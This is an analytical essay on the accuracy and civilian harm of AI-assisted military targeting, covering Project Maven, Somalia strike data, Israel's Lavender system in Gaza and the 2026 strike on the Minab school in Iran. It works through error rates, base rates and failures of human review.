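The models' accuracy varied widely with the conditions. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The first Maven models scored below 30 per cent, and at times below 10 per cent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. In Ukraine in 2022 the models performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. The Americans collected more satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight, after which they began to find Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. An error rate therefore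 applies to one version of a model in one set of conditions, and it can be out of date within days.

The 2024 figures are old, and there seems to be no newer public comparison of Maven with human analysts. The Modern War Institute (2026) still judged that algorithms can surpass people in scale "but not necessarily in accuracy". According to Manson, the Maven team had models for drones in 2025 that could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. The recent figures mostly measure speed. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets US forces could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. Those numbers come without an error rate. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson as saying that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up.

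### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from the olive press where all three had been working. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, that most American surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand.

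Barakat told NPR that the three were civilians. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which goes further than the known facts. In his account, the software found a vehicle and a person decided to attack it. He reports no evidence that Maven labelled the vehicle as hostile. If Barakat is right, the fatal mistake was inferring that a vehicle near the raid was a threat, and the software contributed only by drawing attention to it.

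This is still a serious problem for the claim that better detection reduces harm. Maven worked as intended by finding a real vehicle that people had overlooked, and this would count as a success in an accuracy test. But if the two men were civilians, failing to notice the vehicle would have saved their lives. Better detection protects civilians only if somebody can also identify the people detected, and there may be little time for that in a night raid.

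### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, at about the same time as it reached Iraq and Syria. Its models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the training data at least covered the terrain. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

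Airwars has recorded alleged US strikes in Somalia from 2007 on. It uses official statements, news reports, photographs, videos, social media and military documents that journalists have obtained, according to The Intercept (2020). In November 2026 it compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts, and dividing them gives the deaths per strike:

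| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

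The change in the rate could be due to chance. If the two shares are 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a gap at least that large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. The rise in the number of strikes is too large to attribute to chance. It fits Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster, but it has another plausible cause.

In 2017 the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty before a strike that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The Nation's *Death From Above* explains that US Africa Command could now attack anyone it judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabab, whether or not that person threatened the United States, and that fewer agencies had to vet a strike. Officers lower in the chain of command could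 approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarizes an investigation of 884 American air operations in four countries that linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorizing strikes. The investigation used Airwars' data too, so it isn't independent support. The rules changed about three months into Trump's term, some eight months before Maven arrived, so Airwars' "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. A better comparison would be between those eight months and the months just after Maven arrived, though it would include few strikes.

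A strike on 1 April 2018 shows how hard it is to separate the causes. An American task force watched a pickup on live video, logged each "adult male" who got in or out, and attacked it. The strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter, after the task force mistook them for one man, according to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023). It took place after Maven was introduced and under the looser rules. A program that could tell a child from an adult might have saved them, but without knowing whether the task force used Maven, nobody can tell whether the software contributed to the mistake, failed to prevent it or played no part.

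The counts are uncertain. Hiiraan Online warns that Airwars' broad criteria can attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. The minimum deaths for the two periods total 104, but Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a low estimate of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. That estimate covers incidents with fair evidence or American confirmation, so the November analysis probably includes weaker allegations or newer records.

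Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and he acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise. That conclusion is sound, but the data do not show that AI increased harm either. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The quoted reply gives no figures, but the Pentagon could supply some by releasing a list of the strikes that used Maven. Even with that list, the Somalia data would mainly test the early image recognition and reveal little about the much larger system US forces use now.

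### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare strikes that differ in little except the software. The safest way to start would be to show analysts recorded video from past operations, give a randomly chosen half of them the AI's alerts, and count each group's mistakes. Next, a command could introduce the software in some units before others, under the same rules and against similar targets. The command would have to record which version of the software each unit used.

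Researchers also need to know what was really there, and aerial video alone cannot establish this because people watching it may miss the same civilians the crew missed. American forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, far below even Airwars' low estimate. Amnesty International interviewed survivors and found evidence of 14 such deaths from just five strikes. A model trained on the military's own records would learn to treat many disputed victims as correctly identified fighters, and a test based on those records would count the same mistakes as correct.

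The score must count missed civilians and false targets separately, because overall accuracy can hide a large difference in missed civilians. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recorded scenes contain civilians whom the crew overlooked. A program that flags 90 of those scenes and raises 50 false alarms in the other 900 is right 94 per cent of the time. A program that never raises an alert is still right 90 per cent of the time, but it misses the civilians in all 100 scenes, compared with 10 for the first program.

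A test should report both harm per strike and total harm, as CNA did in Afghanistan. If the number of strikes rises by a factor of *k*, harm per strike must fall by 1 − 1/*k* to keep total harm from rising. The increase in Somalia from 64 to 153 strikes would have required a fall of about 58 per cent. A force that actually went from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 would need a fall of 80 per cent. A higher total does not alone prove that the software was a mistake, because more strikes might shorten a war or replace heavier weapons. Commands should also log every strike they cancel after an alert, because casualty records leave out these near misses, which Lewis and Ilachinski's tools are meant to produce.

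## Lavender and the acceptance of a known error rate in Gaza

The public figures on Maven come from tests, and nobody has published an error rate for its strikes. For Lavender, software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers have given journalists a figure. They say a check found that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked as militants were not militants, and that the army accepted this rate and bombed people based on Lavender's list. The IDF denies this, and outsiders can verify only parts of either account.

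### What Lavender and the Gospel do

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel responded with a bombing campaign that had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Sylvia (2025) describes two programs that combine intelligence into target profiles, which analysts then examine. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) covers fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender covers people.

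Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six unnamed intelligence officers interviewed for *‘Lavender’* (2024), an article in the Israeli magazine +972. They said the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. The officers said the army usually bombed junior militants at night with unguided bombs, and did so in their homes because they were easiest to find there.

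Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, identify Lavender's scoring method as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the program data on a few confirmed militants and a large population of unknown status, and it scores everyone by their likeness to the confirmed cases. The method needs no confirmed civilians, so developers cannot tell from the training data alone how often it flags a civilian. Woodcock and Rehak inferred the method from journalists' reports and did not inspect Lavender itself.

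The IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says an entry in the database is not enough to make someone a target. By its account, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike. The army kept to this position when it updated its account in October 2026. In a statement published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it also denied having any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

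A 2023 lecture makes that last denial hard to accept in full. The head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described at Tel Aviv University a machine that learned from lists of known militants and rated other Palestinians by how closely they resembled those militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to +972 Magazine. He added that people made the final decisions. He did not name Lavender and was describing an operation in May 2021, so he may have meant an earlier system.

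### What other reporting supports

The Guardian published the same six officers' testimony, which +972 had shared with it, so its report is not independent confirmation. In 2025, nine Israeli and American officials told The New York Times that Israel used AI to draw up lists of potential targets for air strikes, according to Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) reports that the Times had also found that officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike.

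The Washington Post's investigation contains evidence for both sides. An intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, according to the NZ Herald. This is consistent with either account, because an officer who spends only 20 seconds on a name still signs off on it. Other people familiar with the army's practices said it had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, All Israel News reports.

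| | +972 Magazine's sources | IDF | Other reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people and marks likely militants | Cross-references existing intelligence | The army used AI to list potential targets |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target is male | Independent examination by an analyst, then approval | An officer must sign off |
| Civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | 15 or 20, set in advance | No preset number; a separate assessment for each strike | Up to 20 per strike |
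| Error rate | About 10 per cent | No figure; the tools reduce errors | No independent figure |

Evidence beyond the six officers' accounts therefore supports the existence of target lists and of high limits on civilian deaths. The 90 per cent accuracy figure and the 20-second reviews appear to come only from the officers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence institute, warns that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

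### The reported plan for error

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill a particular person had to cross-check the evidence that the target was a senior militant, then find out where he lived and when he was home. This was manageable for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October, +972's sources said, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were.

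About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Four of the sources said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior. The army denies that any such kill list existed.

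A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that it was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check could not catch a civilian man whom the software had wrongly marked.

"Mistakes were treated statistically," another source said. The army had estimated an error rate, as gunners do for the scatter of their shells, but it had put almost nothing in place to detect an individual error before a strike. The preset limits could not detect one either, because they only capped how many other people a strike could kill along with the target, on the assumption that the target himself had been correctly identified.

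### What the figures multiply to

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700, but this is the number of people wrongly marked only if the sample came from the same list at the same threshold and the people who checked it were right. Even then, the number of them killed cannot be worked out from this figure, because nobody has published how many of the marked people the army attacked.

The sample's size adds some uncertainty. If 30 of 300 people sampled were wrongly marked, the true error rate could plausibly be between 7 and 14 per cent. Among 37,000 names, that would mean about 2,600 to 5,100 people wrongly marked.

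Multiplying the number of people on the list by the limits on civilian deaths gives a much less meaningful result. If each of 37,000 strikes killed 15 to 20 civilians, between 555,000 and 740,000 would have died, roughly a quarter to a third of Gaza's population. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* quotes a United Nations count of at least 64,656 Palestinians killed in the war, including fighters. The calculation assumes that the army attacked everyone on the list separately, that every strike killed the maximum number of civilians permitted and that the limit never changed. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. Rehak makes a similar mistake by treating a permitted maximum as a minimum when he calculates that 100 targets would mean at least 1,500 civilian deaths.

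The sources also disagree about timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If so, much of it happened before the sample check. Another said that the army added everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking programs a few weeks into the war. The number of people who died because the army decided to trust the 90 per cent figure is therefore unknown.

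The reviews are easier to calculate. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for a single officer.

A limit on civilian deaths per strike also does not limit the total. The New York Times reported a second limit of 500 civilian deaths a day, which the army dropped after a few days. Israel struck about 320 targets a day up to mid-December. At that pace, the daily limit would have allowed an average of about 1.6 civilian deaths per target, far below the per-strike limit of 20. Without the daily limit, the permitted total rose with every target the analysts added.

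### Base rates and the threshold

As with the Patriot's missile warnings, an accuracy figure can mislead here because real targets are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a territory has one million people, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and that a classifier flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 27,000 fighters and 9,700 of the 970,000 civilians. About 26 per cent of the 36,700 people on its list are therefore civilians, even though it clears 99 per cent of all civilians.

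For 90 per cent of the list to be fighters, the classifier could flag no more than 3,000 civilians, or about 0.3 per cent of them. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, makes the same point about facial recognition, which Israel also used in Gaza. A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent among 200,000 people produces 200 wrong matches, not the 2,000 she gives.

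The 90 per cent that +972 reported is a different measure from the 90 per cent in the example. Staff drew their sample from people whom Lavender had already selected, so the result is the share of the list that was correct. It already reflects the rarity of fighters, and reducing it to 74 per cent would count that rarity twice. A commander who hears only that a system is "90 per cent accurate" can't tell which measure that is.

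The result also applies only to the threshold at which staff took the sample. In the invented territory, a stricter or looser threshold might work like this:

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of the list who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (70% of fighters, 0.1% of others) | 21,000 | 970 | 96% |
| Middle (90% of fighters, 1% of others) | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| Loose (97% of fighters, 5% of others) | 29,100 | 48,500 | 38% |

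Lowering the threshold adds people who are much less likely to be fighters than the average person on the list. Moving from strict to middle adds 6,000 fighters and 8,730 others, so only 41 per cent of the new names are fighters. Moving from middle to loose adds 2,100 fighters and 38,800 others, and the share falls to 5 per cent. An officer who has already attacked the top of the list and lowers the threshold to find more targets is choosing from these added names, so the average for the whole list would greatly overstate the chance that a new target is a fighter.

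B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold because commanders were shouting for more. He also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to list civil defence workers and police officers as targets. In Woodcock and Rehak's interview, Rehak adds that the army lowered the threshold when aircraft were still available after the first targets had run out. If these accounts are right, the number of available aircraft helped determine how much evidence the army required.

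The share can also improve. If half the civilians leave the invented territory and all the fighters stay, the middle threshold flags only 4,850 civilians, and fighters make up about 85 per cent of the list. Something similar may have happened in northern Gaza as residents fled. Either way, the army would have needed a new sample after each large change, and the sources describe only one sample.

### What the sample check could not show

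Checking a sample measures error only against the checkers' own definition of a correct answer. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the checkers also counted such people as Hamas, they would have marked some civilians as correct identifications. Affiliation with Hamas is also a broader category than membership of its military wing, because Hamas ran Gaza's government as well.

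The check also covered only whether the names were right. The army then had to connect each name to a phone, connect the phone to a house, and establish that the man was at home that night. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. Suppose that 90 per cent of the names are right, 90 per cent of the phones are still with their owners and 90 per cent of the targets are at home when the bomb falls. If these errors are independent, only about 73 per cent of strikes would hit the intended kind of person (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

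The overall error rate of 10 per cent could combine a very low rate for most people with a very high rate for some groups, such as civil defence workers. The sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. A sample of a few hundred would include only a handful of people from each group, too few to estimate each group's error rate.

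Some errors come from the intelligence fed into the software. Hamas operatives used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and an internal audit found that an Israeli system could not distinguish the two meanings, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Washington Post investigation. Trita Parsi, an analyst at the Quincy Institute, suggested in March 2026 that Israel had bombed a place in Tehran called Police Park because AI mistook it for a police site. He offered no evidence that software had chosen the target, and a person using a map could make the same mistake.

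### Whether a known error rate can justify a strike on one person

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Israel has not joined that treaty, but the IDF says its own procedures require feasible precautions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots points out that attackers must also treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Neither rule sets a numerical threshold or requires certainty, so an army can make some wrong identifications without breaking the law.

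The legal difficulty with the reported method is that officers had more information about the people on the list and did not look at it. Armed forces accept that shells scatter because reviewing the intelligence again cannot make a shell more accurate. Reviewing it can reveal a wrong identification, since the file may show that a man is a rescue worker or that his phone has changed hands. The 10 per cent error rate describes the list as a whole, but the duty to verify applies to each person on it, and knowing that one name in ten is wrong is a strong reason to check each file.

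Staff who checked a sample of several hundred cases by hand identified about a tenth of them as wrong. This is evidence that manual review would have helped, since people who took the time could detect at least some of the errors.

One of +972's sources defended the shortcut, arguing that in war there is no time to build a case against every target and that only senior commanders were worth an officer's time. Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarizes an opinion piece in which Amy Neustein made a broader version of this argument. She argued that Israel had hostages to recover and allies pressing it to finish quickly, whereas the Americans had almost two decades in Afghanistan to study their targets. She thought that relying on human checks alone might have pushed the army towards cruder methods.

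Time pressure does affect what is feasible, but the army had to verify only the people it was about to attack. If a proper check took half an hour and all of the roughly 320 daily targets had come from Lavender's list, about 20 analysts working eight-hour days could have checked them. A real check might take several times longer, but a large intelligence service could still manage it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army which deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use lack of time as an excuse. This argument is persuasive for junior militants at home, who, on the officer's own account, were not important enough to justify an analyst's time. It is hard to maintain both that such a man was too minor to check and that killing him was worth the lives of 15 people around him.

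The other defence is that people make mistakes too. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, and misidentification lay behind about half of the American incidents in Afghanistan that CNA studied. But none of the sources gave an error rate for human analysts assessing the same people. Lavender also left room for human emotion, because people still chose the threshold and the limits on civilian deaths, and several sources described a desire for revenge in the army at the time. It is more useful to compare Lavender alone with Lavender followed by a real check, which could keep the machine's consistency and catch some of its mistakes.

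*Gaza*, a 2024 Human Rights Watch statement, says that no targeting decision should rest solely on a machine-learning tool's recommendation, and the IDF says its rules already require this. The IDF and its critics disagree about whether officers followed those rules. The IDF could settle much of the dispute by publishing how often analysts rejected names Lavender suggested. If one name in ten was wrong and analysts examined each independently, they should have rejected about a tenth of them. A rejection rate close to zero would support the account given by +972's sources.

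### Errors after the strike

The army could also have measured its error rate from the strikes, if it had recorded who died. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* reports that a later +972 investigation found the army logged as a "terrorist" everyone whom the software had marked and a strike had killed. TRT Haber is a Turkish state broadcaster openly hostile to Israel, so its summary needs checking against the original. If the finding is right, a man marked by mistake would count as a correct identification once he was killed. The American records from Somalia have the same problem.

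The same investigation found that the army had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, after tens of thousands of strikes. Even thorough inquiries into those cases would not give an error rate unless the cases were a random sample. Cases that reach investigators through publicity or complaints probably include a higher share of errors than strikes in general, but a strike that killed a whole family may have left nobody to complain. Investigating a random sample of a few hundred strikes, including interviews with survivors and neighbours, would have taken little more effort than the check the army reportedly made before it approved the list.

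## The strike on the Minab school in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and American targeting records still listed it as a Guard facility. The Pentagon examined the mistaken strike at length but has not published its findings.

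Officials involved in the investigation have described parts of it to journalists on condition of anonymity. The fullest account, which Bloomberg gathered in September, also appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials attributed the strike to many smaller failures and several missed chances to correct them, rather than to a single catastrophic decision.

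### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A New York Times report, republished by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), describes other changes. The watchtowers near the building were gone, and the school had three public entrances and blue and pink walls. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and painted rows for assembly.

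The school was next to a real military target. The Guard's navy used buildings on the same block, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) places the living quarters of a coastal missile unit about 165 yards from the school. The Guard compound also had a pharmacy, a gym and a sports field, so an analyst who believed the old label could have mistaken the school's pitch for another of the base's amenities.

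The Associated Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, pieced together the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When school staff learned that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40, they called parents to pick up their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a ride, but they were waiting for their own father. Ten minutes after he left, he heard the explosions.

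The missiles hit the buildings they were aimed at. An imagery specialist told NPR (2026) that the damage showed "very precise targeting", with almost every building in the compound hit. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the school building was on an American target list. The school was therefore misidentified, and a better collateral damage estimate for the neighbouring base would not have prevented the error.

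Estimates of the death toll vary. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. *Do not forget Minab*, in the Tehran Times, puts the total at 168, including staff and relatives, and also gives a later breakdown by the Minab prosecutor.

| Who counted | Total killed | Children killed |
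|---|---|---|
| Airwars, as reported by the Associated Press | 157 to 168 | 123 identified |
| Minab prosecutor, as reported by Tehran Times | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International, as reported by Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian officials in March, as reported by the Oman Observer | At least 175 | Most of the total |
| Iranian state media, as reported by Cohen | 182 | 168 |

Airwars has the best-documented death toll, because it identified 157 of the dead by name. All the children it identified were 13 or younger. The figure of 168 children killed is probably a mislabelled total, since other Iranian accounts give 168 for everyone killed. The number of missiles is also uncertain. Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, Tehran Times says at least three missiles did, and the Associated Press could not determine how many.

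### The analyst's note and the target database

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a remark about it in a digital tool. Bloomberg first reported this in June, in a story the Los Angeles Times also ran as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The New York Times found that the analyst also told one other person. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database.

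Nobody has published the note's wording. Bloomberg's sources say the analyst remarked on changes at the site, while a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. If the note only mentioned changes such as a new wall and entrance, someone would have had to investigate further, but the word "school" should have been enough to rule out the building as a target at once.

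The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. In 2020 GAO found that it had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its planned replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is meant to automate more of the updating. Both are now in use, but the full changeover is years behind schedule. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

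That doctrine also describes MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. The two lists are supposed to check each other, but a single entry that wrongly records a school as a naval facility can put the school on the target list and will leave it off the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that cuts to the center had stopped its work on updating the list.

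MIDB's weakness was an old problem. In the mid-2010s, some of its data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered as his workforce was "spread thin". The harm at Minab was hardly novel, because planners had seen an outdated record lead to a strike on the wrong building 27 years earlier.

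The Defense Intelligence Agency's priorities may explain why nobody corrected this record. The agency, which runs both databases and helps develop targets, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. Iran's navy was a lower priority until the Trump administration made it a leading target of the war. Intelligence officers are supposed to check the agency's old data against newer satellite imagery, but targeting staff were using seven-year-old pictures of Minab, according to the New York Times.

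Even those pictures should have raised doubts. If the New York Times has their age right, they were taken in early 2019, seven years before the strike, when the fence, the separate entrances and the pitch were all in place. In that case, having someone re-examine the pictures the staff already had and ask what the building was now used for would have helped more than getting newer ones.

### The last days before the war

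The officials told Bloomberg that the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, leaving only days to assess and approve the targets, according to The New Indian Express (2026). A similar effort to update old records on North Korea, begun in 2017, had taken more than a year for the critical targets alone.

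Analysts therefore started with the threats that seemed most urgent, mainly mobile missiles and aircraft. They put fixed sites, including the one at Minab, in lower tiers and could not update their information on all of them in time, as International Business Times UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'* recounts. This order was sensible for checking targets but a poor reason to strike unchecked ones on the first day. A mobile launcher may leave within hours, but an attacker can delay striking a building until someone has checked it. Planners wanted to cripple the Guard's navy before it could respond, but they could have hit the parts of the base they had confirmed and held off on the rest.

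The databases contained prompts for this rechecking. Three sources told CNN that MIDB and MARS marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the prompts as repeated alerts built into the target-development software.

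It would help to know how many records carried such a warning. If most of the Iranian ones did, commanders could learn little from it about which to recheck first, much as Patriot crews learned little from the message about "very long run times" in 1991. Commanders could still have ordered staff to start with buildings in towns, where those with old labels are most likely to have an unrecorded civilian use.

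Commanders could also have requested target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target in which officials look for new imagery and for disagreements about what a site is. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it started the formal vetting process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

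Specialists in civilian harm had also routinely reviewed targets in recent years, though no rule required it. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one under the cuts that followed the Pentagon's 2022 action plan. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica's reporting, notes that the command later restored a few of the posts. None of these specialists reviewed Minab before the strike. The investigators blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning, so more staff would not have been enough unless commanders had involved them. The team's work included mapping civilian life around a target, which gave it a better chance than most of noticing a school, but it might also have started from the label in the database and missed the error.

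### Why repeated review failed

Many people handled the Minab target. Targeting normally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. According to The New Indian Express, investigators found that confidence in the target's military label stayed high at every stage.

In a hypothetical example, four reviewers check each proposed target, and each misses 20 per cent of the errors. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 per cent, of the errors get past all four. A list of 1,000 targets with 50 errors would then have an average of 0.08 errors left after review, so most such lists would have none. But if all four reviewers trust the same wrong record, nearly all the errors in that record can get through, however careful each reviewer is.

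Real reviews fall between these extremes. Suppose that 10 per cent of errors lie in a record that every reviewer trusts, and that the reviewers catch the rest independently. The share that gets through is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0016, or about 10.1 per cent, which is about 63 times the share with full independence. Adding a fifth reviewer who reads the same record lowers it only to 10.0 per cent. If the fifth reviewer instead works from a separate source and catches 80 per cent of the remaining errors, it falls to about 2 per cent.

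Minab illustrates this common-cause failure. The reviewers had different jobs, most of which did not include asking whether the building was still military. A lawyer can correctly conclude that a naval facility is a lawful target, and a commander can rightly judge that striking it serves the campaign's aims, without either knowing that it has become a school. Each approval could also reassure the next reviewer, although it added no evidence about the building.

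A launch crew normally fires a Tomahawk at distant coordinates without seeing the target, so the Minab strike also lacked the final visual check that an aircrew might have made. Better evidence of how the building was used may have existed. International Business Times UK reports that surveillance in December 2025 showed dozens of people in the school courtyard. If American analysts had those pictures, someone needed to connect them to the target before the strike.

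The lone analyst of 2019 noticed what later reviewers missed, apparently by looking at what was on the ground. Armed forces can build on this by giving one reviewer recent images and local maps, without the official label, and asking what the building appears to be. That reviewer would make some mistakes, but not the same ones as the database.

### Three accounts of AI's part

Many people who discussed the strike publicly first suspected AI, but in March several officials rejected that explanation. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor that the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists were at fault. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports their account and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. He notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings,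 and that software can process far more material than a human team. Officials told the New York Times that month that investigators had considered whether AI caused the error and thought it unlikely.

These sources are convincing about where the error began. The fence was there by 2016, and Project Maven started in 2017, so the software cannot have caused the site's original classification. Albergotti's claim that AI would have avoided the mistake is weaker, because Central Command was using Maven for this list and the school stayed on it. A program may be able to search business listings, but this helps only if someone has set it up to do so and to act on the result.

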